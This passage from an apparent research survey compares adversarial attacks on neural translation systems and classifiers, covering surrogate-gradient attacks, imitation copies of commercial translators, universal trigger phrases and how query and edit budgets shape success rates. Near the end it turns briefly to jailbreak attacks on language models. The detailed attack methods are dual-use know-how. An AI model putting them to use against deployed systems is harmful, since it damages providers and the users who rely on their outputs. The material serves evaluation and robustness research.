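| TDOA | Classifier trained on the target's outputs | Probably 50 | 1 or 5 |
| Trained rewriter | Other translation systems, during training | None | 1 |
| Difficulty estimator | The estimator | None | 1 |

### TransFool: gradients on a surrogate

TransFool looks for a changed sentence x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible on the surrogate:

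L_adv + α·L_sim + β·L_LM

L_adv = (1/l) Σ log p(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

L_sim = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′))

L_LM = −(1/k) Σ log q(xᵢ′ | x₁′, …, xᵢ₋₁′)

The reference translation has *l* tokens and the source has *k*. L_adv is low when the surrogate gives the reference translation a low probability. L_sim compares each original token with the one now in its place, using their embeddings vᵢ and vᵢ′ from a language model. Unchanged tokens add nothing to L_sim, so it is low when there are few replacements and they are close to the originals. L_LM is the logarithm of the changed sentence's perplexity under that language model, *q*, and is low for fluent text. Sadrizadeh and colleagues set α to 20 and β to 1.8.

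In each round, the attack moves every token's embedding a small step in the direction that lowers the sum. The new embeddings usually lie between real tokens, so the attack replaces each one with the nearest real token. After one small step, the nearest token is nearly always the previous one, so the sentence doesn't change. The attack then takes its next step from the new embeddings, not from those of the real tokens. After enough steps, an embedding ends up closer to a different token, and the sentence changes, as when "Oregon" became "Quebec".

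The attacker queries the target only after this, to check the stopping rule. Both that rule and L_adv use a human reference translation. An attacker without one could presumably use the target's translation of the original sentence instead.

When Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the translation model's own embeddings instead of the language model's to find the nearest token, the white-box attack succeeded about as often, but average source similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

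The surrogate doesn't have to translate into the same language as the target. With an English-German surrogate, TransFool succeeded on 61% to 62% of sentences against two English-French systems, using about 24 queries each. With French and German swapped, it succeeded on 64% to 66%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that the attack finds failures that different models share. This is plausible because all the models translate the same English sentences, but some of the apparent transfer may only reflect outdated reference translations, since the French and German references both contain "Oregon".

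A round trip through French tested whether the attack caused real translation errors. Meaning preservation, measured with the learned metric BLEURT-20, was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the attacked ones. The attack therefore did cause errors, though the drop is much smaller than the fall in BLEU would suggest.

### Relaxed optimisation: drawing 100 sentences

TransFool works on one sentence at a time. The relaxed-optimisation attack, also by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, instead learns a probability for every vocabulary token at each position in the sentence. The original tokens start with the highest probabilities. Over 100 rounds on the surrogate, the attack raises the probability of tokens that harm the translation while keeping the sentence close to its original meaning.

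The attack learns these probabilities using a gradient, which measures how a small change in them would affect the damage. To make the gradient possible to calculate, the attack uses Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the tokens' scores and then blends their embeddings, usually with most of the weight on one token. This blend changes smoothly with the probabilities. If the attack drew a single token instead, a small change in a probability would usually leave the draw the same, so its effect on the damage wouldn't show.

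The objective has an adversarial term and a similarity term, but no separate term for fluency. The similarity term uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding words, and it gives rare words more weight because changing them tends to alter the meaning more. In one white-box example, the attack changed "working group" to "working Players" in a sentence about migration and integration. The phrase "Migration and Integration Working Players" then appeared in English in the German translation.

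In the black-box attack, the attacker draws 100 sentences from the learned probabilities, submits them all to the target and keeps the one with the worst translation. The attack succeeded against mBART50 on 66.3% of English-French sentences with Marian as the surrogate, and on 65.2% with full access to mBART50. For English-German, it succeeded on 62.1% with the surrogate and 66.5% with full access.

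Trying so many sentences probably explains why the lack of access cost so little. Suppose only 1% of the drawn sentences would fool the target. If the draws were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so even a rough surrogate can be useful. Learning the probabilities took 2.9 seconds per sentence, and drawing and testing the 100 sentences took 16.6. No draw depends on the translation of another, so the attacker can submit all 100 in one batch. An attacker who only wanted to halve the BLEU score could submit them one by one and stop at the first success, which would often take far fewer than 100 queries.

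### Training a copy of the target

Marian is a public model with no special connection to the target. Wallace and colleagues instead trained their surrogates on the target's translations. They submitted 4.5 million English sentences to each English-German system and had Google translate about 2.1 million Nepali sentences into English. The resulting copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news text.

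An attacker can copy a target without knowing how it works. In a simulation, a copy with a different architecture, trained on a different kind of text, scored 33.8 BLEU, compared with the target's 34.6, though it needed three times as much data. The copies also behaved like their targets. Comparing a copy's translations with its target's gave a BLEU score of 69.7, higher than the 62.1 between two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points.

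The attack replaces one token at a time, using the copy to choose each replacement. For each position in the sentence, it uses the gradient to select the 50 tokens expected to help the attacker's goal most, then tests each one on the copy. It then makes the best replacement across the whole sentence. A 25-token sentence takes 1,250 tests per replacement, but the attacker runs them all on their own computer.

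In the antonym test, the attack succeeded against the copy of Google's system on 87.5% of 200 sentences, changing about 10% of the tokens. About 38 of the successful sentences, or 22%, also worked on Google itself, for an overall success rate of 19%. The overall rates for Systran and Bing were about 18% and 10%. If the attacker submits each sentence that succeeded on the copy to Google once, the attack takes between four and five queries per success, not counting the training data.

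Wallace and colleagues also tried a Transformer trained on public data instead of Google's translations. Its attacks transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half as often as attacks from the copy, so collecting 4.5 million translations only about doubled the transfer rate. An attacker who doesn't mind which sentences break could use the public-data model and submit twice as many candidates. That would take about six extra queries per success, so the copy would save queries overall only after roughly 800,000 successes. The copy makes more sense for an attacker who wants to break particular sentences or can collect translations cheaply.

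An attacker can also use an imitation model to find phrases that work on almost any sentence. The attack adds seven random tokens to the end of the text and improves them over a batch of sentences instead of a single one. For Systran, it found the German word "Siehe" ("see"), repeated seven times. Adding this phrase to an English sentence reduced the BLEU overlap with the usual translation to 5.5, compared with about 60 after adding seven random tokens. Another phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests. An attacker can reuse these phrases without a new search for each sentence, but a reader would almost certainly notice them.

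A provider can make copying less useful. Wallace and colleagues had the target generate 100 alternative translations and output one that was still accurate but would push the copy's training in the wrong direction. At the strongest setting, this reduced transfer from 38% to 27%, but it also lowered the quality of the target's translations and required much more computation.

### TDOA: a classifier as the surrogate

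TDOA needs far less data because its surrogate doesn't translate. Wang and colleagues designed it for classifiers whose set of labels isn't fixed, and they treat a translation as one label out of an unlimited number. The attack has four steps:

1. Submit the auxiliary texts to the target. Turn each text and its output into embeddings and join them together.
2. Sort the joined embeddings into three clusters, and train a classifier to predict a text's cluster from the text alone.
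3. For the sentence under attack, find the cluster whose texts are least similar to it. Delete each word in turn to see which deletions most increase the classifier's probability for that cluster.
4. Starting with the most influential words, replace each with the synonym that raises this probability the most. Stop when the classifier's prediction changes or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

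In the paper's example, the classifier gives the sentence "Mike hate this awful food" a 6% probability of belonging to the most distant cluster. Deleting "hate" or "awful" raises that probability the most, so the attack changes those words first, replacing "hate" with "abhor".

This makes sense for sentiment, because if the clusters roughly match positive and negative, pushing a text towards the opposite cluster should change its label. It is less clear why this should cause a mistranslation. The clusters probably group sentences by subject or tone, and the classifier gets no information during training about which sentences the target translates badly. The 12-layer classifier also gets only six updates, since it trains on 50 texts in batches of 32, with three passes through the data.

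The attack checks similarity only after making a replacement, so the final sentence's similarity can fall below 0.94. Average similarity in the translation tests was between 0.86 and 0.88, so part of the measured damage may reflect changes in meaning instead of translation errors. Wang and colleagues found that the clustering-based surrogate clearly outperformed ordinary surrogates, but they tested this only on classification.

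Several of the same researchers also wrote *No Query, No Access* (2025), about attacking text classifiers without querying them.

### Training a model to rewrite sentences

Except for the universal phrases, all the attacks so far run a new search for each sentence. Reinforcement learning moves the search into training, where a model tries edits, receives a reward for the harmful ones, and learns to produce them directly. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* uses this approach to edit single tokens, and Zogaj and colleagues use it to rewrite whole texts.

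They start with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and ask it to make an English text harder to translate while keeping its meaning, grammar and approximate length. The model writes several versions of each text, and a program scores each version. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score *r* with the others for the same text:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

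If four versions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5, so the model becomes more likely to write text like the last version and less likely to write text like the others.

The score is a weighted sum of five rewards:

r = r_difficulty + 0.4·r_length + 0.8·r_meaning + 0.5·r_acceptability + 0.2·r_errors

The difficulty reward is five times the fall in reference-free COMET, limited to between −2 and 2. The length reward is highest when the rewrite is about as long as the original, and becomes a penalty when the rewrite is less than half or more than twice the original's length. One grammar reward comes from a model that classifies sentences as acceptable English or not, and the other from LanguageTool's error count.

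The meaning reward is 0.5 if the embeddings of the two texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise. After weighting, failing this test lowers the total reward by 0.8 points. The model can make up the difference by lowering COMET by a further 0.16, about the average fall the final model achieved. A rewrite that abandons the original meaning can therefore still score well. Zogaj and colleagues accept this, since faithfulness was not an explicit goal. An earlier version gave more reward for greater similarity, but with it the model made only minimal edits and its output degenerated sooner.

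The model learned to use slang and idioms. It changed "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool" to "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked". COMET fell from 0.67 to 0.40 for one translation system but rose from 0.47 to 0.59 for the other. In another text, a celebrity's "valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" became a "swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". This rewrite is lively English, but it almost reverses the meaning, from selling luxury to ordinary people to slumming it with them.

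The fall in average COMET from 0.63 to 0.48 was measured on the WMT25 texts used to train the rewriter. On unseen WMT24 texts, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54, so the rewriter learned more than tricks for particular passages. But both tests used the same metric and the same two English-Italian systems as the training: NLLB, a multilingual model, and a model from the Helsinki-NLP group. Rewriters trained on only one of the systems give better evidence of transfer. The table gives average COMET scores on WMT25.

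| Source text | NLLB | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Rewriter trained on NLLB | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Rewriter trained on Helsinki | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Rewriter trained on both | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The rewriter trained only on NLLB did as much damage to the Helsinki system as the one trained on Helsinki itself. An attacker can therefore use a trained rewriter to prepare a text for a new system without querying that system, though two systems are not many to generalise from.

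Awkward English is probably not the main reason the German raters also found the translations worse, because how naturally a text read correlated only weakly with how well it was translated (0.20 over 50 texts). The raters did not judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, so the study can't show how many would work as attacks on the original text.

### Following a difficulty estimator

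Kalikman and colleagues use no translation system in their search at all, only the difficulty model Sentinel. Its gradient estimates how much each possible token replacement would lower the predicted translation quality. The search keeps about 50 versions of a text, tries around 3,000 replacements per round, and keeps the versions with the lowest value of

D + 20·L_grammar + 50·L_cohesion

where D is Sentinel's predicted quality. L_grammar penalises text that a classifier considers unacceptable English. L_cohesion might look like a limit on changes in meaning, but it compares each version with the average of the other current versions, not with the original. The whole group can therefore drift away from the original together.

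The attack has two variants, ATO-Direct and ATO-TwoPhase. ATO-Direct replaces only whole words, usually one to three. ATO-TwoPhase can also replace parts of words, which makes the text harder to translate but often turns it into nonsense. It then runs a second search that minimises perplexity to make the text readable again, but doesn't check whether the text is still hard to translate.

The sentence about the Iraq Study Group shows how the meaning gets lost. The first phase turned it into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase repaired the English, but nothing required it to restore the mention of the Iraq Study Group, and it produced a sentence about an odd old man insulting Marta at the market. Sentinel rates this sentence as harder than the original, though it looks simple enough for a beginner learning the language.

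Kalikman and colleagues then translated 200 altered texts into five languages with three systems. ATO-TwoPhase lowered average xCOMET from 0.93 to 0.82, and ATO-Direct lowered it to 0.86. ATO-TwoPhase lowered the score by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma. The search used none of these systems, so this is a stronger test of transfer than the one by Zogaj and colleagues.

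However, a much simpler method lowered the score further. When Kalikman and colleagues replaced two words in each text with random common words, xCOMET averaged about 0.75 over the same systems and languages. It is therefore hard to tell how much the estimator contributes, since much of the fall may come from putting unexpected words into a sentence. The rewriter that Zogaj and colleagues trained on Sentinel also failed to lower COMET, which is another reason to doubt how much the estimator helps.

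The optimised texts might still be better English than the random ones, which the human raters did not see. The raters gave ATO-TwoPhase 2.4 out of 5 for grammar and 2.8 for plausibility, compared with 4.0 and 4.4 for the original texts. ATO-Direct did slightly better, at 2.9 and 3.0. Average perplexity did not reflect these lower ratings, at 68.5 for ATO-TwoPhase and 69.3 for the originals. The rating for translation quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4 with ATO-TwoPhase, a drop not much larger than the margin of error.

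This method saves queries but still takes a lot of computation. Producing two sets of 350 texts took about 204 hours of GPU time, mostly for the second phase of ATO-TwoPhase. Zogaj and colleagues do most of their search once, during training, and can then rewrite a new text in a single pass.

### What a test set needs

Someone building a test set doesn't need to make the model mistranslate a particular sentence, so if an edit changes the meaning, they lose only the old reference translation. They still need a source text with a correct translation, and some of the altered texts barely have one. For example, ATO-TwoPhase produced a sentence saying that certain methods "will not mince to people" who already have type 1 diabetes, and NLLB translated this into German as the methods not being helpful to them. Kalikman and colleagues count this as an error, but a human translator might well have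 made the same guess. A more useful example is a text about a fight at Dollywood. After ATO-TwoPhase altered it, NLLB left out a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before.

A test set can also be unfair to the systems used to build it. A rewriter trained against NLLB may learn that model's weaknesses and make NLLB look worse than its competitors. Training on several systems reduces this risk, and using only a difficulty estimator avoids directly favouring or penalising any one system. The builder can also have people read the results and discard those that make no sense, which is much easier when any difficult sentence is acceptable.

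## What do published comparisons show about queries and edits?

Researchers need to run several attacks on the same system and report each one's success rate, edit size and query count to find out whether larger edits save queries. Sadrizadeh and colleagues did this for TransFool and WSLS. Wang and colleagues later compared five attacks on commercial translation services, but reported a similarity score instead of an edit distance. The trade-off is easier to see in work on text classifiers, where some researchers have fixed the edit size and counted the queries.

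### TransFool against WSLS

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked mBART50 with both TransFool and WSLS. TransFool generated its adversarial sentences on a surrogate model, Marian, while WSLS searched on mBART50 itself. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half.

| Translation from English | Attack | Success rate | Token error rate | Queries | RDBLEU | RDchrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
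| French | TransFool | 70.2% | 17.1% | 27 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| French | WSLS | 56.2% | 31.3% | 1,423 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| German | TransFool | 66.8% | 16.7% | 23 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| German | WSLS | 44.3% | 29.1% | 1,262 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | TransFool | 63.3% | 14.8% | 36 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Chinese | WSLS | 40.0% | 32.4% | 1,782 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

In all three languages, TransFool succeeded more often, changed about half as many tokens and made about one-fiftieth as many queries. This comparison shows no trade-off between queries and edits, because the same attack used fewer of both.

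The main reason is probably that TransFool can search with Marian's gradients, which requires no queries, while WSLS has to use mBART50's translations to find which replacements do harm. The comparison therefore shows how useful a good surrogate is, but not how many extra queries an attacker would need to make an edit smaller.

Attacks prepared only on a surrogate model often fail against the target. When kNN and Seq2Sick prepared French attacks on Marian without feedback from mBART50, the attacks succeeded against mBART50 only 34% and 26% of the time, although both methods changed more tokens than TransFool. TransFool may do better because it prepares better sentences or because it can test about 27 of them. The researchers do not report its success rate with a single submission, which would help separate the two explanations.

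### Different goals and stopping rules

The two attacks also had different goals. TransFool stops once the BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value, which is below the 50% needed for success. WSLS instead lowers the round-trip score and stops only when it finds no further improvement, so its query count can include queries made after it had already succeeded. With TransFool's stopping rule, WSLS would have needed fewer queries and probably fewer edits, but the published figures do not show how many fewer.

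The damage scores fit this explanation. Both attacks removed 58% of the BLEU score on average for French, but TransFool's success rate was 14 points higher. TransFool tends to stop soon after passing the threshold, so it spreads the same total damage over more sentences. WSLS did more damage than TransFool as measured by chrF in French, and almost twice as much in Chinese. An attacker who wanted to ruin a few translations completely might prefer WSLS, if they could make the queries it needs.

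TransFool also does well on another metric when its stopping rule uses that metric. Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaced BLEU with BLEURT-20 in both the stopping rule and the success criterion, and the white-box version on Marian succeeded on 72.6% of French translations, compared with 69.4% using BLEU. In a fairer test, WSLS would also minimise the score used to judge success.

The settings in the appendices raise two further doubts, the first about the choice of back-translation model for WSLS. The German figures in the table come from runs with Marian. With the model from the original WSLS experiments, which gave the 52% success rate mentioned earlier, WSLS closed a third of the gap with TransFool, although source similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.81. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model does not greatly affect WSLS, which seems too generous to their own comparison.

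They also chose TransFool's settings using the first 1,000 of the 3,003 sentences in the English-French test set. This probably matters less, because they tuned the attack on Marian and the same settings worked well in other languages.

### Are TransFool's edits really smaller?

TransFool's lower token error rate may partly result from counting edits in tokens rather than words. WSLS normally replaces 20% of the words, but its replacements are often rare words that a tokenizer splits into several pieces. In a 26-word sentence about supporting orphans and children affected by AIDS, WSLS replaced six words (23%), changing "AIDS" to "CPR_mannequins" and "programming" to "i_Lifetv", among others. The share of changed tokens would be higher.

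Sadrizadeh and colleagues had no access to Google Translate's tokenizer, so they measured their attack on it in words rather than tokens. TransFool changed 20.9% of the words, about the same share as WSLS normally does. The Google attack was a separate run, but its sentences had almost the same average similarity and perplexity as those for mBART50. If the edits were also similar, counting words would remove most of TransFool's advantage in edit size.

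TransFool's edits still seem to preserve more of the meaning. TransFool scores higher than WSLS on BLEURT-20 in all three languages, by 0.06 to 0.12. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, however, the two attacks have similar scores for French (0.85 and 0.84), and WSLS scores higher for German. In the AIDS sentence, TransFool changed "infected/affected" to "Disabled/afflicted", dropped the "s" from "skills" and altered a bracket.

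These milder edits also damaged the translation less. The Chinese translation of TransFool's sentence loses little except the reference to programming, whereas the translation of WSLS's sentence refers to "non-toxic support" for children affected by "CPR camouflage".

A comparison within TransFool suggests that larger edits can raise the success rate. With full access to mBART50, TransFool succeeded on 60.7% of French translations and changed 10.6% of the tokens, compared with 70.2% and 17.1% when it used Marian as a surrogate. The German and Chinese results follow the same pattern. Less access to the target should make an attack harder, so the larger edits probably explain at least part of the improvement.

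### Five attacks on commercial services

Wang and colleagues attacked the translation services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu with English sentences from OPUS-100, a collection of translated text. The table gives the relative decrease in BLEU for each service and language. The query and similarity columns give the range across all six tests. The table lists the attack by Chertkov and colleagues as PROTES, the name of its optimiser. The query counts for TDOA exclude the queries used to train its surrogate.

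| Attack | Queries | Similarity | Google, French | Alibaba, French | Baidu, French | Google, Chinese | Alibaba, Chinese | Baidu, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTES | 35–57 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| TransFool | 8–18 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Morpheus | 4–6 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| TDOA-1 | 1 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
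| TDOA-5 | 5 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Of the three older attacks, Morpheus, which only changes the forms of words, does the least damage in every test, but it needs few queries and keeps the source fairly similar in meaning to the original. PROTES does more damage, but it makes about seven to ten times as many queries as Morpheus and has the lowest similarity. On Google's English-French system, TransFool did slightly more damage than PROTES with less than half the queries and much higher similarity.

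It is unclear how well these results represent the older attacks. Chertkov and colleagues used PROTES to find nonsense strings, so Wang and colleagues must have adapted it to attack real sentences, but they do not explain how. The original attack also had a budget of 1,000 queries, not a few dozen.

TransFool did far worse in tests by Wang and colleagues than in those by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, who created it. On Google's English-French system, Wang and colleagues measured a relative decrease in BLEU of 0.21, compared with 0.55 in the original tests. Different test sentences, later versions of Google's system, or differences in how each group set up the attack could explain some of the gap.

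The damage scores from Wang and colleagues are also odd because the decreases in BLEU and chrF never differ by more than 0.03 for any attack. BLEU usually falls much more than chrF, and in the earlier Google test TransFool reduced chrF by only 23%. Such similar decreases could occur if a few translations failed completely and the rest hardly changed, or if the researchers calculated the scores differently.

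The cleanest comparison in the table is between TDOA-1 and TDOA-5, because both use the same surrogate and the same kind of edit. Submitting five candidates instead of one took a few more queries and increased the damage slightly, by 0.03 to 0.08. The change in meaning was not noticeably larger, as similarity fell by less than 0.01.

TDOA-5's largest lead over the best older attack is 0.11 in BLEU damage, and PROTES does more damage than TDOA-5 on Baidu's English-Chinese system. Wang and colleagues write that TDOA surpasses earlier results by up to 0.64, but that figure is TDOA's total damage on Alibaba's English-Chinese system, where PROTES did the same amount.

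These results do not show how much text each attack changed. TDOA replaces words with synonyms, so it could replace several and still score 0.88 for similarity. Morpheus could get the same score by changing a few word endings. The results also do not include a success rate, so they cannot show how many translations each attack broke.

### Measuring the trade-off on classifiers

Classifiers make the trade-off easier to measure, because every successful attack has the same result, a changed label. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* reports queries, success rates and the share of text changed for several attacks. The table shows results against a small BERT model on two sets of film reviews, IMDB (215 words on average) and Rotten Tomatoes (20 words on average). The query counts cover only successful attacks.

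| Attack | IMDB: queries | IMDB: text changed | IMDB: success | Rotten Tomatoes: queries | Rotten Tomatoes: text changed | Rotten Tomatoes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level hybrid | 362 | 9% | 98% | 38 | 15% | 77% |
| Greedy | 425 | 7% | 99% | 50 | 17% | 78% |
| PWWS | 1,498 | 5% | 100% | 139 | 12% | 86% |
| CLARE | 29,460 | 1% | 100% | 1,605 | 7% | 100% |

The greedy attack, like the ranked-order search described earlier, starts by deleting each word in turn. The hybrid attack first deletes whole sentences, then looks for influential words in the sentence that mattered most. This saves queries on long texts but can miss a more influential word in another sentence, so the attacker may have to replace more words.

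On IMDB, the hybrid attack needed 15% fewer queries than the greedy one but changed 9% of the text instead of 7%. The "2% increase in edits" is therefore two percentage points, which means the hybrid attack changed roughly a quarter more text.

The number of queries rises steeply as attacks change fewer words. In a 215-word review, the four attacks change about 19, 15, 11 and 2 words. Going from 19 changed words to 15 takes 63 more queries, going from 15 to 11 takes about 1,100 more, and going from 11 to 2 takes another 28,000.

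The first three attacks all take their synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, so the differences between them come largely from how they search. CLARE gets its replacements from a language model, so some of its advantage may come from better candidate words. Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every search the same replacements, and they also found diminishing returns.

The trade-off between queries and edits does not always appear, because a better search can sometimes reduce both. On Rotten Tomatoes, the hybrid attack used fewer queries than the greedy one and changed slightly less text. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, another version of the hybrid attack cut queries from 593 to 475, reduced the changed text from 12% to 11% and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%.

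### Limiting the edit or the queries

The same researchers also limited how many words an attack could replace. They compared greedy selection with a method that splits the text into three parts, deletes each part in turn, and repeats this within the most influential part. In a 215-word review, the splitting method finds the first word to replace after about 15 queries, while greedy selection needs 215. The query counts below include failed attacks.

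| Words the attack may replace | Greedy: queries | Greedy: success | Three-way split: queries | Three-way split: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 238 | 18% | 46 | 12% |
| 5 | 247 | 27% | 64 | 19% |
| 15 | 279 | 56% | 133 | 41% |
| No limit | 433 | 99% | 475 | 98% |

Greedy selection succeeds more often than the three-way split at every limit, but it sometimes needs more queries per success. With a limit of three words, it needs about 1,300 queries per success, while the three-way split needs about 390. Without a limit, greedy selection needs slightly fewer, about 440 compared with 480. An attacker who has many texts to choose from and must keep the edits small would do better with the three-way split.

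*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) limited queries instead. Its attack trains a surrogate on a different dataset for the same task, then keeps the first half of the text and uses GPT-2 to write a new ending that the surrogate is likely to misclassify. It submits only this one text. As Na and colleagues lowered the limit from 20 queries to one, other attacks' success rates fell to almost zero. With one query, Q-Faker was well ahead of them on every dataset.

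With a limit of ten queries, Q-Faker succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one test of detecting sensitive information, and the next-best attack succeeded on 4.1%. PWWS and TextFooler never succeeded. The texts averaged 22 words, so an attack that starts by deleting each word in turn would usually run out of queries before it replaced any. Its score of zero therefore doesn't show that it would fail with a higher limit.

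Q-Faker uses only one query but makes a large edit. In one 12-word sentence about two people, it changed "part of enrons office of the chairman" to "part of the same enrons group", a word distance of five. Na and colleagues found that keeping less than half of the original raised the success rate but sharply reduced similarity. Human raters scored the versions that kept half of the original at about 3.8 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning, slightly below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required.

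### What carries over to translation

The general pattern probably holds for translation too, because attackers there also choose among many possible edits, and a longer search gives them more chances to find a small one that works. Zhang and colleagues also saw diminishing returns when they extended the WSLS search, although they measured time and damage, not queries and edit size.

The size of the savings is much less certain. The news sentences that Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked averaged 26 or 27 words, so the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews are a better guide than the IMDB reviews. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the hybrid attack used only 12 fewer queries than greedy selection. CLARE changed one or two words where greedy selection changed three or four, but it needed 32 times as many queries. CLARE also succeeded on more reviews, so the two averages cover different sets of reviews.

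Most of these classifier attacks also used the model's probabilities, so some of the methods would need to change for translation. Deleting a word from a review shows how much the classifier relied on it. In translation, deleting a source word should remove something from the output even if the system works perfectly, so a fall in BLEU does not show that the word is a good one to attack.

Attacks on language models that return only a label are closer to translation in this respect. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the emotion in short messages. CE Attack made 17 queries per text and succeeded 58% of the time, with a similarity of 0.93. LimeAttack made 26 queries per text and succeeded only 23% of the time, though the extra queries may have helped it keep similarity at 0.98. TDOA's success rate rose from 41% with one submission to 64% with five, while similarity fell by less than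 0.01.

None of these comparisons reports both queries and edits for a language model used as a translator. Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only as classifiers, and Na and colleagues did the same with several open models. Kalikman and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash as a translator, but their search never queried it and could change the meaning of the text.

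## Why does a success rate mislead without both measures?

An attack's success rate depends on how many queries the attacker may make and how much they may change the sentence. Raising either limit gives the attacker more chances to succeed, so a high rate can come from a good attack or from generous limits. Changing the limits can also change which of two attacks has the higher rate.

### Success as a function of two limits

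Suppose an evaluator runs an attack on N sentences and records each successful example, its edit distance, and the number of queries made up to that point. For sentence i, let mᵢ(q) be the smallest edit distance among the successful examples found within the first q queries. If there are none, mᵢ(q) is infinite. The success rate is then

ASR(q, d) = (1/N) Σ 1[mᵢ(q) ≤ d]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In words, ASR(q, d) is the share of sentences for which the attack finds an example within edit distance d in at most q queries. Plotted against q and d, it forms a surface that never falls as either limit rises. A single success rate is the height of this surface at one point.

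Researchers who test optimisation programs use the same approach. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) uses the share of runs that reach a given quality within a given number of evaluations. For a translation attack, each evaluation is a query, and quality is the edit distance of the best successful example so far.

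An evaluator can compute the whole surface from one run per sentence, but the result may understate how well the attack could do under a tight limit. An attack allowed to change only two words might search differently from one allowed to change ten. If a particular limit matters, it is safer to rerun the attack with that limit.

### Two attacks on five sentences

In this made-up example, two attacks try to break the same five translations. Both stop at their first success on each sentence, and attack B gives up on the last sentence after 1,000 queries. Edits are counted in words.

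| Sentence | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 queries, 4 edits | 300 queries, 1 edit |
| 2 | 25 queries, 5 edits | 350 queries, 2 edits |
| 3 | 30 queries, 4 edits | 500 queries, 1 edit |
| 4 | 40 queries, 6 edits | 700 queries, 2 edits |
| 5 | 45 queries, 5 edits | Fails |

The winner depends on the limits.

| Limits | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| At most 2 edits | 0% | 80% |
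| At most 50 queries | 100% | 0% |
| At most 50 queries and 2 edits | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who reported only the first row would call A the better attack. Someone who could change at most two words might then choose A and never succeed. With a limit of 400 queries and four edits, both attacks have a 40% success rate.

### Leaving out the failures

Attack B averages 463 queries over its four successes. If the attacker lowers the limit per sentence from 1,000 queries to 400, B breaks only two sentences, yet this average falls to 325. B also uses 1,200 queries on the three sentences it fails to break. If failed attempts are included, B's queries per success rise from 713 to 925.

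Published averages over successful attacks can come from very few cases. Na and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 texts per dataset, with a limit of ten queries per text. On one spam dataset, the SememePSO attack had a success rate of 0.1%, so its listed average of 5 queries comes from a single text. If the attack used all ten queries on each of the other texts, it made nearly 10,000 queries for one success.

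Much of the recent work on this problem concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer a request it should refuse. As in attacks on translation, the attacker submits text and reads the output, so queries can be counted the same way. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreak attacks with a limit of 100 queries per request, and counted each failure as 100 queries. The table shows two of the attacks, averaged over five language models. Best-of-N submits random variations of a prompt, while TAP uses a second language model to rewrite it. The middle row gives the published averages. The other two rows are calculated from those averages and the success rates, which were 81.3% for Best-of-N and 70.3% for TAP.

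| Average number of queries | Best-of-N | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Successful requests only | 29 | 15 |
| All requests | 42.5 | 40.3 |
| All queries divided by successes | 52 | 57 |

TAP seems to need half as many queries when the average covers only successes, but it needs slightly more per success when the queries spent on failures are included. Every failure adds the full limit of 100 queries, so the average over all requests depends on that limit and is meaningful only when reported with it.

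The average edits and average queries in a single table sometimes cover different sets of attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that they average character changes over only the attacks that removed the chosen word, but include failed attempts in their query counts. Their random attacker failed more often than the gradient-guided one, so its average edit count leaves out more of the difficult sentences. The true difference in the edits the two attackers need is therefore probably larger than the difference between the published averages.

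### Unequal limits and stopping rules

Even when two studies count every query, their success rates may be for different numbers of queries or edits. In tests by He and colleagues on a small Llama model, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Both results are correct, but they support opposite claims about which attack is better.

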